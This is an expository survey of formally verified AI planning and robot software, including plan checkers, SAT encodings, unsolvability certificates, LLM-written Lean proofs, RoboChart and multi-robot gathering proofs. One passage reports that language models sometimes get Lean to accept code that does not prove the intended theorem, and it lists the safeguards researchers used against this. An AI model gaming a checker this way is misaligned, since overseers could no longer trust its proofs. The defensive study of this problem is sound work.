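A plan is valid if every action is applicable when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal. Suppose the path runs from the shed through location1 and location2 to the gate, with one spanner at location1, one at location2 and two loose nuts at the gate. Bob can walk to location1, pick up the spanner, walk to location2, pick up the other spanner, walk to the gate and tighten both nuts. This plan has seven actions. If he leaves location1 without its spanner, he can no longer succeed, because the path only goes one way.

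A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it returns a plan whenever one exists. Soundness alone is not very useful, since a planner that never returns a plan is sound.

### Checking finished plans

The cheapest way to get soundness is to leave the planner unverified and check each plan before the robot starts. A checker only has to go through the actions in order and update the state, which is far easier than finding the plan. Most planning competitions use a checker called VAL, written in C++. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, built an alternative in Isabelle/HOL and proved the following theorem, given here in simplified notation:

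```
check_plan P π = success  ⟷  wf_problem P ∧ valid_plan P π
```

The left-hand side is a fast program that stores its data in search trees. The right-hand side consists of mathematical definitions, which require the problem P to be well formed, so that, for example, every predicate gets objects of the right type, and π to be a valid plan in the sense above. Several refinement steps connect the two sides, so someone who wants to know what the checker accepts can read the definitions and ignore the program. The definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines in Isabelle/HOL, compared with 224 lines for the corresponding code in VAL and 163 in INVAL, a Lisp checker whose author tried to stay close to the official meaning of PDDL.

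The definitions could still be wrong, so Abdulaziz and Lammich also proved facts that should follow from them. For example, a well-typed plan never leads to a state with an undeclared predicate or an object of the wrong type.

Verified programs are often slow. Abdulaziz and Lammich mention a verified model checker that is about 400 times slower than SPIN. Their plan checker does much better. In Visitall, one of the most demanding domains they tried, its longest run took about two and a half times as long as VAL's. INVAL's longest run took 39 times as long as their checker's. They made their checker this fast by repeatedly finding the slow parts, replacing them and adjusting the proofs.

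The comparison also revealed errors in both older checkers. VAL crashed on 111 of the competition plans. It also confused some atoms that are identical once spaces are removed, such as `(P OA OB)` and `(P O AOB)`, so it could accept an invalid plan in which an action needed the first atom but only the second was true. It sometimes rejected valid plans that contained an action without preconditions. INVAL ran forever on domains with circular type declarations. Apart from the crashes, none of these errors had appeared on the competition problems, which suggests that more testing on the same problems would not have revealed them.

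The parser that converts a PDDL file into input for `check_plan` is unverified, so it is part of the trusted base. Hill and colleagues (2020) wrote a library for the proof assistant Agda that turns each plan into a proof, which Agda then checks, instead of verifying a plan checker once. They also proved that the logic behind these proofs is sound with respect to the usual meaning of plans.

### Verifying the planner

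An unverified planner combined with a verified checker is sound, because the robot can discard any plan that fails the check. But the planner may miss plans, and only a proof about the planner itself can rule that out. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (Abdulaziz and Kurz, 2020) gives such a proof in Isabelle/HOL for a widely used method, which translates a planning problem into a formula of true-or-false variables and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true.

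The translation needs a limit h on the length of the plan. It creates a variable for each atom at each of the times 0 to h, and one for each action at each of the times 0 to h − 1. The formula then combines several kinds of conditions:

- The atoms at time 0 match the initial state, and those at time h satisfy the goal.
- If an action happens at time t, its preconditions hold at time t and its effects hold at time t + 1.
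- If an atom changes between t and t + 1, some action that causes this change happens at time t.
- Two actions that interfere with each other do not happen at the same time.

Without the third condition, the SAT solver could produce a plan in which the nuts become tight without any action tightening them. The fourth lets actions that don't interfere with each other share a time step, which keeps the formula smaller. Values that satisfy the whole formula describe a plan, which a decoder then extracts.

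Abdulaziz and Kurz proved that if a problem has a valid plan with at most h actions and the encoder produces a formula, that formula is satisfiable (completeness up to the limit h). They also proved that any plan the decoder returns is valid (soundness). Further theorems list the only reasons the encoder or decoder can fail, such as a malformed problem or an action whose effects depend on conditions.

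This planner does not rely on the SAT solver's positive answers being correct, because the decoder first checks that the values satisfy the formula. Relying on a negative answer requires either a verified SAT solver or a verified checker for the solver's proofs, and both exist. Even then, a negative answer only rules out plans with at most h actions. To rule out all plans, h must be an upper bound on the length of the shortest plan. Abdulaziz, Norrish and Gretton had already verified algorithms that compute such bounds, so Abdulaziz and Kurz describe their encoding as the last missing component of a verified planner. In 2019, Abdulaziz, Gretton and Norrish also verified a compositional planning algorithm, which divides a problem into smaller ones and combines their solutions.

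The proofs about the encoding have about 17,500 lines, while the generated program has about 1,200. The verified encoder is roughly ten times slower than Madagascar, an established SAT-based planner, and often runs out of memory because it builds the whole formula before writing any of it to a file. With limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB, the SAT solver Kissat found solutions to 986 of Madagascar's formulas in the Logistics domain but only 358 of the verified encoder's. When the verified encoder finished, however, Kissat usually solved its formulas much faster than Madagascar's.

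Abdulaziz and Kurz then used their encoder to test Madagascar. For at least 24 problems, Madagascar produced a formula with no solution although a plan of the permitted length existed. A robot with such a planner might give up on a task it could do, and a plan checker would not detect the error because there would be no plan to check.

The theorems cover only what happens after another planner, Fast Downward, translates PDDL into a simpler format. That translation has not been proved correct. *AI Planning Languages Semantics* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2020) gives Isabelle/HOL definitions and verified checkers for both formats, so a finished plan can still be checked in either one.

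### Proving that no plan exists

A plan is its own certificate, since anyone can check it by going through its actions. When a planner reports that a problem has no solution, there is no plan to check, and a list of failed plans would not prove this because the number of possible plans is infinite.

A certificate that a planning problem is unsolvable can be a set of states that the robot can never leave. *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (Nicodemus, 2026) describes three conditions for such a set: it contains the initial state, it contains no goal state, and every action applicable in one of its states leads to a state in the set. Membership of the set is therefore an invariant.

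Suppose Bob has to tighten two nuts but there is only one spanner. Consider the set of states in which loose nuts outnumber usable spanners and no nut is both loose and tightened. The initial state is in this set because it has two loose nuts and one usable spanner. Walking and picking up spanners change neither number, and tightening a nut reduces both by one, so loose nuts always outnumber usable spanners. This means at least one nut is always loose, but the goal requires none, so Bob never reaches it.

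Nicodemus proved in Lean that such a set exists exactly when the problem is unsolvable. Each direction of the proof takes fewer than twenty lines. If a problem is unsolvable, the set of all reachable states is one such set.

That set may be enormous, so practical certificates describe sets of states with formulas instead of listing their members. Even so, no format is likely to work well for every problem. Abdulaziz and Kurz explain that short certificates cannot exist for all unsolvable problems unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal. This is one of their reasons for verifying the planner.

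Eriksson, Röger and Helmert developed a more flexible system, in which a planner proves step by step that certain states are dead, meaning that no valid plan passes through them. For example, if Bob needs both spanners, any state where he is at location2 without the spanner from location1 is dead. Eriksson's C++ program Helve checks these proofs. While building a verified replacement in Lean, Nicodemus found a serious error in Helve. One rule requires a check that one set of actions is contained in another, but Helve loaded the second set twice and compared it with itself, so the check always succeeded.

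In principle, this error makes it possible to prove any problem unsolvable unless its initial state already satisfies the goal. Helve rejects Nicodemus's general proof because of an unrelated restriction, but modified versions work for particular problems. His Lean checker was not ready to replace Helve when he completed the thesis. It could not check real certificates because he had not yet implemented the formulas for sets of states.

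Similar certificates can show that a robot has found a lowest-cost plan. If the plan has cost B, the certificate must show that no plan costs less. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) use an invariant about pairs (s, c), where s is a state and c is the cost so far. The invariant must hold for the initial state with cost 0, every action must preserve it, and it must fail for every goal state with a cost below B. They prove that if such an invariant exists, no plan costs less than B.

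### One program for every problem in a domain

Spanner problems are easy for people because one strategy solves all of them: Bob picks up every spanner on his way to the gate, then uses a different one for each nut. A program that takes any problem from a domain and returns a plan for it is called a generalized plan. Stein and colleagues had earlier used large language models to write such programs in Python. In 14 domains, the programs solved every test problem, but showing that a program would solve every other problem in its domain required a proof by hand. In 2026, Stein and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, write both the program and the proof in Lean.

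A Python converter first translates the PDDL domain into Lean. Objects become natural numbers, and each predicate becomes a function that returns true or false. Facts that no action can change, such as the links between locations, go into a separate part of the state, which saves the proof from having to show that they stay the same. Every action gets a precondition and a function that computes the next state. The central definition and the theorem look like this, slightly adapted:

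```lean
def ValidPlan : List PlanAction → State → Prop
  | [], _ => True
  | a :: rest, s => actionPre a s ∧ ValidPlan rest (actionApply a s)

theorem solveComplete (s : State) (g : Goal)
    (init : ValidInit s) (goal : ValidGoal s g) :
    ValidPlan (solve s g) s ∧
    SatisfiesGoal (runPlan (solve s g) s) g
```

Here `solve` is the generalized plan, and `runPlan` computes the state after all the plan's actions. The theorem guarantees that for every permitted initial state and goal, `solve` returns a valid plan that reaches the goal. This holds for any number of locations, spanners and nuts.

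Stein and colleagues give a pen-and-paper argument that the translation preserves the meaning of PDDL. The main step shows that applying an action in PDDL and then translating the new state gives the same result as translating first and applying the action in Lean. The converter has no machine-checked proof, so it must be trusted. Abdulaziz and Lammich avoided this by defining PDDL once inside Isabelle/HOL, whereas the converter generates new definitions for each domain.

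#### What people have to supply

PDDL has no notation for the set of problems that a generalized plan should solve. Stein and colleagues therefore wrote this part by hand in Lean, as the conditions `ValidInit` and `ValidGoal`, using the programs that generate competition problems as a guide. For Spanner, the conditions include these:

- There are at least as many spanners as nuts.
- The links contain no cycles.
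- All nuts are loose at the start.
- The goal is to tighten every nut.

The theorem would be false without the first condition, as the example with two nuts and one spanner shows. Making the conditions too strict is a less obvious mistake, because the theorem is still true. It then covers fewer problems than the user expects, or none if the conditions contradict each other.

Stein and colleagues also supplied invariants, such as the fact that every nut is always either loose or tightened. These follow from the other conditions and the actions, but stating them means the language model doesn't have to find them. The model still has to prove that every action preserves them, and it gets up to five attempts.

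#### Writing the program and the proof

GPT-5.6-Sol received the strategies as pseudocode from the earlier study, after Stein and colleagues had checked them and revised them where necessary. It first had to write `solve` in Lean. If Lean rejected the code, or if the program failed on one of six small test problems, the model received the error message and tried again. It succeeded in all 13 domains, in ten at the first attempt and in three after one correction.

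VAL checked the plans for the test problems. Its known errors do not matter much here, because the final theorem does not depend on those tests.

Stein and colleagues first had the model write the whole proof at once, with up to six rounds of corrections. This worked in seven domains. In the other six, it returned a message that the proof was too complex to write in one go. They then let it write a sketch, with lemmas it could leave unproved at first. They added the parts to Lean one at a time, so the model only had to repair the parts Lean rejected. This produced proofs for five more domains.

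| Domain | Method | Exchanges with the model for the proof | Definitions and lemmas it wrote for the proof | Total time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | All at once | 3 | 15 | 13 |
| Ferry | All at once | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Grippers | All at once | 3 | 23 | 13 |
| Heavy | All at once | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Hiking | All at once | 2 | 16 | 12 |
| Logistics | All at once | 3 | 46 | 20 |
| Satellite | All at once | 4 | 17 | 27 |
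| Blocksworld | Sketch | 24 | 42 | 30 |
| Goldminer | Sketch | 36 | 71 | 47 |
| Miconic | Sketch | 11 | 27 | 25 |
| Rovers | Sketch | 45 | 66 | 54 |
| Spanner | Sketch | 36 | 46 | 49 |
| Transport | No proof | | | |

The twelve successful domains took about five hours in total. Earlier automatic methods had worked only in very simple cases, such as Logistics with a single vehicle.

The exception was Transport, for which the model never produced a complete proof that Lean accepted. The Transport program may well be correct, since it solved all the easy and medium test problems from the 2023 competition.

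Stein and colleagues also selected their 13 domains from the 17 in the earlier study. They left out Gripper because it resembles Grippers, Beluga because language models struggle to find a strategy for it, and Minigrid and Visitall because it is hard to state which of their problems have a solution. A robot's real tasks could easily have either of the last two difficulties.

Language models sometimes get Lean to accept code that does not prove the intended theorem. Stein and colleagues therefore rejected code that introduced new notation or macros, changed the original theorem, or used axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. They also rechecked the finished file from scratch with a separate checker.

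### Why the Spanner program always works

The program for Spanner has two phases. In the first, Bob collects all usable spanners at his current location, follows the link to the next location and repeats until there are no more links. In the second, the program assigns an unused spanner to each nut in turn. A proof can follow the same structure.

Bob must first reach the gate. Lean must check that the program terminates, so the walking function has a counter that starts at the number of objects in the problem and decreases with each step. The proof must show that Bob reaches the gate, at the end of the path, before the counter runs out. This holds because the links contain no cycles, so Bob never visits a location twice, and there cannot be more locations than objects.

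Bob must also arrive with all the usable spanners. During the walk, every usable spanner is either in his hands, at his current location or further along the path. This is true at the shed, where he has not passed anything yet, and it stays true because he collects everything at a location before he leaves. At the gate nothing lies ahead of him, so once he collects what is there, he has every usable spanner.

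In the second phase, there are always at least as many usable spanners as loose nuts. The condition on the initial state guarantees this at the start, provided that all spanners are usable, and each tightened nut reduces both numbers by one. So as long as a nut is loose, Bob has a usable spanner for it. After the program has gone through all the nuts, none is loose, so by the invariant that Stein and colleagues supplied, every nut is tightened, which is the goal.

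A short lemma joins the two phases. It states that one plan followed by another is valid exactly when the first is valid from the initial state and the second is valid from the state where the first ends. The converter generates this lemma for every domain, along with others that list what each action leaves unchanged.

### Actions that fail

All of these theorems assume that the robot knows the initial state, that every action has exactly its stated effects, and that nothing else changes the world. A real robot may drop a spanner or find that someone has moved it. If each action independently works 99% of the time, the seven-action plan goes as modelled about 93% of the time, and a 50-action plan about 61%.

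The obvious remedy for a failure is to observe the new state and plan again. The verified SAT-based planner can replan from any state, because its theorems restrict the initial state only by requiring a well-formed problem. The theorem about the Spanner program assumes that all nuts are loose at the start, so it no longer applies once Bob has tightened the first nut. The program would probably still work, since it skips nuts that are already tight, but somebody would have to prove this under weaker conditions. If there were only as many spanners as nuts, a spanner that broke without tightening its nut would make the problem unsolvable.

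The assumption about effects also depends on the layers below the plan. The effect of `walk` is that the robot is at the next location. The theorems about collisions do not prove that the robot gets there, so the plan also needs a theorem that does, such as the one by Mitsch and colleagues about reaching a waypoint.

#### Actions that take time

In basic PDDL, actions are instantaneous and happen one after another. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) drops both restrictions. In its Isabelle/HOL definitions, an action has preconditions and effects at its start and at its end, and a condition that must hold in between. For example, a lift's door must stay closed while the lift is moving. Several actions can run at once, but two changes may not happen at the same moment if they interfere, for instance if one deletes an atom the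 other needs.

They proved that their checker accepts a timed plan exactly when it is valid by these definitions. On problems from the 2014 planning competition, the checker always gave the same result as VAL. It was consistently slower than VAL but never took more than a second to check a plan.

VAL requires a minimum gap, set by the user, between interfering actions, and it rejects valid plans if the gap is too large. Abdulaziz and Koller's definitions accept any gap greater than zero, which makes them simpler and removes a setting that people can get wrong. But a plan in which one robot leaves a doorway a microsecond before another enters it then counts as valid, although no pair of robots could carry it out reliably. The theorem assumes that every action starts and ends exactly on schedule, so an engineer would still have to add safety margins to the plan or the model.

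Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, extended this work to timed problems without a solution. They verified a translation from such problems into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. A model checker can then search the automata and produce a certificate, which an existing verified program checks. According to Nicodemus, the method gives guarantees similar to those of his own checker, but it cannot certify the answers of existing planners because they do not produce such certificates.

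#### Actions with uncertain outcomes

In a Markov decision process, an action can have several outcomes, each with a known probability. The solution is a policy that chooses an action for every state, so if Bob drops a spanner, the policy already specifies his next action. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz published verified algorithms for solving such problems in 2021, and later verified a method that computes approximate policies. Somebody still has to supply the probabilities, and the robot has to know which state it is in.

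## Decision programs and groups of robots

A plan or policy specifies which action to take, but a program on the robot has to start each action, detect when it has finished, and react when an obstacle appears or an operator presses the stop button. Engineers often design this program as a state machine, a diagram of states joined by arrows called transitions. A transition can have a trigger (an event that sets it off), a guard (a condition that must hold) and an action.

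RoboChart, developed mainly at the University of York, is a graphical language for such diagrams. Each diagram has an exact mathematical meaning in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation that describes programs by the events they can take part in. Researchers have used this meaning to write proofs in Isabelle/HOL, model-check designs and step through them by hand. They have also generated code from a diagram and run it on physical robots.

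### Proving that a state machine never gets stuck

*Automated Verification of Robot Software Models with Assume-Guarantee Reasoning in Isabelle/HOL* (Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues, 2026) proves that state machines are free of deadlock, meaning that a machine can always take a transition unless it has reached a final state. The main example is a robot that drives towards a destination one step at a time. The variable `obs` is 1 if there is an obstacle and −1 if there is none. The whole numbers `pos` and `dest` are the robot's position and its destination.

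| State | Transitions |
|---|---|
| Detect | If obs = 1, go to Stop. If obs = −1, go to Move. |
| Move | If pos = dest, signal arrival and go to Stop. If pos < dest, add 1 to pos and go back to Detect. |
| Stop | Go to the final state. |

This machine would get stuck in Detect if `obs` were 3, and in Move if `pos` were greater than `dest`. The proof therefore needs an invariant:

```
(obs = 1 ∨ obs = −1) ∧ pos ≤ dest
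```

Every state that satisfies the invariant has a transition whose guard is true. The only transition that changes a variable adds 1 to `pos`, and its guard requires `pos < dest`, so `pos ≤ dest` still holds afterwards.

Other programs on the robot can also write to `obs`, so the proof assumes that they respect the invariant and shows that the machine's own updates do too. If a faulty sensor driver writes 3 into `obs`, the theorem no longer applies.

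A person supplies the invariant, and Isabelle usually completes the proof automatically. For each state, it shows that the machine performs at least one event and reaches one of its states with the invariant still true. The same argument applies from that state, so the machine never gets stuck. Yan and colleagues proved in Isabelle that this method is equivalent to the standard CSP definition of deadlock freedom. They only sketch the proof that it matches deadlock freedom as defined on the diagram. The program that translates diagrams into Isabelle is part of the trusted base.

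If the proof fails, a second command searches for values that leave the machine stuck. It found such values in a machine with 9 states and 13 transitions that helps a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, keep navigating after a sensor failure. With a minimum rotation of −1 and a maximum of 0, no transition was possible. The proof succeeded after Yan and colleagues corrected the guards.

They also verified the safety monitor of an underwater vehicle, which switches between normal operation, reduced speed and emergency manoeuvres. The monitor has only 5 states and 18 transitions, but some of its variables are real numbers. The model checker FDR ran out of memory on it, and replacing the real numbers with just five integers did not help enough. The Isabelle proof took about four seconds because it treats the variables as symbols instead of listing their values.

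Deadlock freedom is a modest property, though. The same proof would still work if the two guards in Detect were swapped, so that the robot drove on when there was an obstacle and stopped when there was none. The theorems also cover the transitions of only one machine at a time and assume that trigger events arrive, so two machines that each wait for a message from the other could still block each other. Yan and colleagues leave whole controllers to future work.

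### Stepping through a design

*Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (Ye, Foster and Woodcock, 2023) gives RoboChart a second formal semantics in Isabelle/HOL, based on interaction trees. An interaction tree is often infinite and contains everything a program could do. At each point, the program ends with a result, takes an internal step or offers a choice of events, with one branch for each event. Isabelle can turn such a tree into a Haskell program that computes only the branches it needs. A person can then animate the model, which means playing the part of the robot's surroundings by choosing events and watching the response.

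One of Ye and colleagues' two models describes a robot that patrols a corridor with positions from −3 to 3. They started it at −3 and expected it to report moves to −2, −1 and 0, but it reported −2 twice, then −1 twice. Two state machines in the model share the position variable, and an update takes several messages to reach both, so one machine can act on an old value. The researchers used FDR to confirm that RoboChart's official meaning allows this run. The fault was therefore in the model's design, and the animator had reproduced it correctly.

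The words "formally verified" in the title refer to the animator. Isabelle's code generator preserves the meaning of the definitions it translates, but Ye and colleagues translated both RoboChart models into Isabelle by hand. They used FDR to check only individual runs, which does not prove that the translation is correct for all runs. The animator also shows only some of the permitted behaviour. In the middle of the corridor, the model allows the robot to go either way, but the animated robot always goes right. The official semantics also allows a reset away from position 0, but this never happens in the animation.

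Interaction trees can also support proofs, as *Unifying Model Execution and Deductive Verification with Interaction Trees in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) shows for other software models. The deadlock proofs by Yan and colleagues use a separate Isabelle library for CSP.

### From a diagram to two physical robots

Li, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Formal design, verification and implementation of robotic controller software via RoboChart*, took one design all the way to hardware. Their robot explores an area and looks for a charging station. They used FDR, not a proof assistant, to check four requirements:

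- When the stop command arrives, the robot stops.
- When the robot finds the charging station, it flashes its lights and stops.
- When it detects an obstacle and there is no stop command, it turns or reverses.
- When it detects an obstacle and there is no stop command, it reads its odometer (the sensor for distance travelled) immediately.

An earlier version of the design failed because it could keep requesting odometer readings forever without reversing or accepting the stop command, and could use an old reading to decide whether it was stuck. The corrected version met all four requirements, and each check took a couple of seconds.

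A program then generated C++ code from the diagram, and the code ran in a simulator and on two small robots, an e-puck and a hexaberry. Nobody has proved this code generator correct. Instead, Li and colleagues recorded what the robots did and used FDR to check that those runs were possible in the model.

The hardware also caused problems that the model did not cover. The time allowed for a turn had to be different in the simulator and on each robot. An infrared beacon disturbed the distance sensors, so the robots avoided obstacles that did not exist until Li and colleagues filtered the readings. A robot that avoids a nonexistent obstacle still satisfies the third requirement, which only concerns what the software does after it receives an obstacle event.

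In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) combine FDR, the probabilistic model checker PRISM and Isabelle, since each suits different requirements. Engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English, and software translates them for one of these tools. The results go into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe. When the design changes but the requirements do not, the tools can update this evidence automatically. The case studies include a robot that removes screws and another that delivers mail.

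### Agents that act on beliefs and goals

A state machine's designer decides in advance how the robot responds in each state. An agent program instead keeps lists of the robot's beliefs and goals, and chooses actions by rules that refer to both. For such programs, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) proposes proving that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. The proof needs no model of the outside world because it concerns only the agent's decisions given its beliefs.

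*Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (Jensen, 2022) builds a framework in Isabelle/HOL for agents written in the language GOAL. An agent's beliefs must not contradict each other, and it must not have a goal that is impossible or that it believes it has already achieved. When the agent comes to believe that it has achieved a goal, it drops that goal. Each rule gives an action to take if a certain condition on the agent's beliefs and goals holds.

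The framework takes about 2,400 lines, and the correctness proof for a simple agent takes another 1,100. The agent comes from Blocks World for Teams, a test environment in which agents collect coloured blocks from rooms. A property from an earlier proof about such an agent, in the appendix to Jensen's *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* (2021), gives an idea of the reasoning. Here B means "the agent believes", G means "the agent has the goal", and P stands for the part that stays the same:

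```
P  =  B color(ba, red, r1) ∧ ¬B holding(ba) ∧ G collect(red)

B in(r0) ∧ P   ensures   B in(r1) ∧ P
```

In words, the agent wants a red block, believes that block ba in room r1 is red, and does not believe that it is holding ba. If it believes it is in room r0, it will eventually believe it is in r1, and everything in P will still hold.

A proof of such a property has three parts. First, the action goTo(r1) leads from the left-hand condition to the right-hand one. Second, every other action the rules permit either keeps the left-hand condition true or makes the right-hand one true. This second part would fail if the rules also allowed the agent to go to room r2. Third, the schedule is fair, so every action eventually gets another turn. When goTo(r1) is next scheduled, the left-hand condition must therefore still hold unless the right-hand one has already become true. Chaining such steps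 together can show that the agent eventually collects the block.

The conclusion is only about what the agent believes. Like the theorems about plans, Jensen's proofs assume that every action works as described and nothing else interferes, so if the door to r1 is locked, the agent still believes that it has gone through. A real robot would need to update its beliefs from its sensors, and a further proof would have to show that those updates are correct.

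### Language models as decision makers

Some robots now get their decisions from a language model, which has no list of rules to examine. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into steps, each with a precondition and a postcondition that language models write from the instructions. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish what each later step requires, but the model itself is not verified. For a warehouse robot, such a check could catch a step that drives to a crate before any step has located the crate.

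Wang and colleagues tested the method on software repairs and questions about research papers, not on robots. Their central assumption is also too weak for safety, because it states only that a language model *can* produce a result that meets the postcondition when its precondition holds. In the notation of the earlier sections, this has the form ⟨α⟩φ, whereas a safety theorem needs [α]φ, which covers every possible answer. Another part of the system looks for the faulty step after a run, sometimes with a second language model as judge. By then a robot may already have hit something, so its movements would still need a separate check, such as the one that brakes when a command breaks the rules of a proved model.

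### Robots that look, compute and move

Even a simple shared decision, such as where to meet, can be impossible for several robots. Pactole, a Coq library, contains proofs about groups of very limited robots. Each robot looks at where the others are, computes a destination, moves there and then forgets everything. The robots have no names, send no messages and all run the same program.

An adversary called the demon decides which robots act in each round. It also chooses each robot's coordinate system, so the robots need not agree on directions or units of length. The demon must be fair, meaning it can never ignore a robot forever. In Coq, the robots' program is a function from what a robot sees to a destination. A theorem can therefore begin with "for every program", as an impossibility proof requires.

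#### A program that gathers the robots

Courtieu, Rieg and colleagues proved in Coq that any number of robots can gather at one point, first on a line and then, in *Certified Universal Gathering in R² for Oblivious Mobile Robots* (2016), in the plane. The one exception is a start with the robots in two equal piles. On a line, three rules are enough:

1. If one location has more robots than any other, go there.
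2. Otherwise, if robots occupy exactly three locations, go to the middle one.
3. Otherwise, the outermost robots stay where they are, and the rest go to the midpoint between them.

Suppose five robots start at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 10. The third rule applies, and the midpoint is 5. The demon first lets only the robot at 1 move, and then only the robot at 3. Two robots are now at 5 and every other occupied location has one, so the first rule sends everyone to 5.

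The proof uses a quantity that keeps shrinking. The robots may switch from the third rule to the second or first, and from the second to the first, but never back. While one rule is in force, each move reduces the number of robots that are not yet where the rule sends them. Since the demon is fair, such a move always happens eventually.

The robots also never form two equal piles on the way. Under the third rule, the outermost robots stay put and the others stay between them, so at least three locations remain occupied. Under the second rule, if one of the outer piles empties, the middle pile is larger than the remaining outer pile.

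No program can guarantee that two equal piles of robots will meet. If the program sends each robot to the other pile, the demon moves all the robots at once and the piles swap places. If it sends them anywhere else, the demon moves one pile at a time and adjusts the robots' units of length so that they see the same picture every time, and the piles never meet. Courtieu and colleagues proved this impossibility in Coq too.

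#### Too many Byzantine robots

A Byzantine robot ignores the program, and the demon controls what it does. In *Certified Impossibility Results for Byzantine-Tolerant Mobile Robots* (2013), Auger, Bouzid and colleagues consider an easier task than gathering, in which the honest robots only have to get closer and closer to some common point. They proved in Coq that no program can guarantee this if too many robots are Byzantine, which means at least half when all robots act in every round.

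Suppose two honest robots are at 0 on a line and two Byzantine robots are 1 metre away. The program moves the honest robots by some distance d. If d is not zero, the Byzantine robots move by the same amount, so the honest robots see the same arrangement in the next round and move by d again. This repeats forever, so the honest robots never settle near a point. A successful program must therefore have d = 0.

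In the second situation, one honest and one Byzantine robot stand at each end. With suitable coordinates, both honest robots again see two robots at their own location and two robots 1 metre away. They have no memory, so they cannot distinguish this situation from the first and stay where they are. The Byzantine robots stay too, so the honest robots remain 1 metre apart forever. A second theorem lowers the threshold to one third if the demon may leave some robots out of a round.

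#### What these models leave out

The gathering theorem idealises the robots in several ways:

- They are points, so they can pass through each other and stand on the same spot.
- They see all other robots at any distance and can count how many are in a pile.
- Their measurements and calculations are exact.
- A robot that moves always reaches its destination before anyone looks again.

These assumptions matter in practice because if a sensor is off by a millimetre, a pile of three robots may look like three separate robots, and the program may then apply the wrong rule. The impossibility results also depend on idealisations, since robots that can remember, communicate or recognise each other may be able to do what these robots cannot.

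### A proposal to verify a sheaf-based planner

*Sheaf-Theoretic Planning* (Hernández and Sánchez-Soto, 2026) describes a planner for groups of robots that miss some of what happens around them. For example, while one robot is away recharging, another rearranges the blocks the first was working with. When the first robot returns, its memory no longer matches what it sees. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that would turn the remembered scene into the observed one, so the robot can update its memory and continue.

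The planner also merges two robots' histories into a longer one if they agree about the period both robots observed. A sheaf is the mathematical structure for fitting together local pieces of information in this way. The described implementation is a program in the logic language Prolog that runs on a Raspberry Pi and considers explanations of up to ten actions.

Hernández and Sánchez-Soto write that recent work in Lean 4 provides the tools to verify "the entire reasoning stack". They list four verification tasks:

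| Task | Proposed method, in plain words | Proposed tool |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic consistency | Prove facts about a logic in which a statement need not be either true or false | HeytingLean, in Lean 4 |
| Temporal reasoning | Formalise how time intervals overlap and contain each other | Lean's mathlib |
| Agreement between robots | Use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that never increases, to show that the robots' estimates settle | LeanCat or Coq |
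| Reasoning core | Define the meaning of a tiny programming language built from a few basic operations | Lean 4 or Isabelle/HOL |

The paper contains no Lean or Coq code and no proofs of theorems about the planner, so the table lists only planned work. One passage says that the formalisation is under way, but the conclusion lists verification in Lean 4 as future work.

Even if someone completed all four tasks, the Prolog program would remain unverified unless a further proof connected it to the mathematics. A more useful first theorem, similar to those about plan checkers, would be that every explanation the program returns leads from the remembered scene to the observed one. A second could be that the program finds an explanation whenever one with at most ten actions exists. Neither would prove that the explanation is what happened, because different sequences of actions can leave the blocks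 in the same arrangement.

Formalising the theory would also expose some loose statements. The paper uses a matrix that measures disagreement between robots, and says that the multiplicity of its eigenvalue zero is the number of consistent overall histories. This multiplicity is actually the dimension of the space of consistent solutions. If two robots only have to agree on one real number, the dimension is one, but any real number will do, so there are infinitely many consistent solutions.

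## State estimation and stability

The planners and decision programs described so far take the robot's state as given, but software has to estimate that state from sensors, many of which measure it only indirectly. For example, the accelerometer in a humanoid's body measures the combined effect of gravity and the body's acceleration. The reading shows which way is up when the robot stands still, but when it walks, leaning and speeding up can produce the same reading. Software that confuses the two may make the robot fall.

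A controller then acts on the estimate, and its corrections can move the robot further from its target. If the line-following robot of the first section steers back so hard that each step multiplies its offset by −1.2, an offset of 1 cm becomes −1.2 cm, then 1.44 cm, and after 20 steps the robot is 38 cm from the line. An estimator that overcorrects can also make its error grow. Stability theory covers both cases, where a controller has to shrink the distance from a target and an estimator has to shrink its error.

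### Lyapunov's argument

Let x be the state, a list of numbers such as angles and speeds, and suppose it changes according to a differential equation x′ = f(x). Write Φ(t, x) for the state after time t if the system starts at x. A state x₀ with f(x₀) = 0 is an equilibrium, which means that a system that starts there stays there. It is Lyapunov stable under the following condition:

```
for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that
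‖x − x₀‖ < δ   implies   ‖Φ(t, x) − x₀‖ < ε   for all t ≥ 0
```

An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if, for any chosen distance, a system that starts close enough to the equilibrium stays within that distance of it. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, every system that starts near it converges to it. The hanging position of a frictionless pendulum is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable, because the pendulum keeps swinging forever after a small push.

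Using this definition directly would usually mean solving the differential equation. Lyapunov's method avoids that with a function V that is zero at x₀, positive everywhere else and never increases as the system moves. If V is differentiable, the last requirement becomes an inequality about single states:

```
V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ 0
```

To see why such a function proves stability, let m be the smallest value of V at distance exactly ε from x₀. Since m is positive and V is continuous and zero at x₀, there is a δ > 0 such that V is below m within distance δ of x₀. If a system starts there, V starts below m and never increases, so the system never reaches distance ε, where V is at least m.

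For a pendulum with friction c, V can be the energy. With θ as the angle from the hanging position, ω as the angular speed and convenient units:

```
θ′ = ω,   ω′ = −sin θ − cω
V  = ω²/2 + 1 − cos θ
V̇  = −cω²
```

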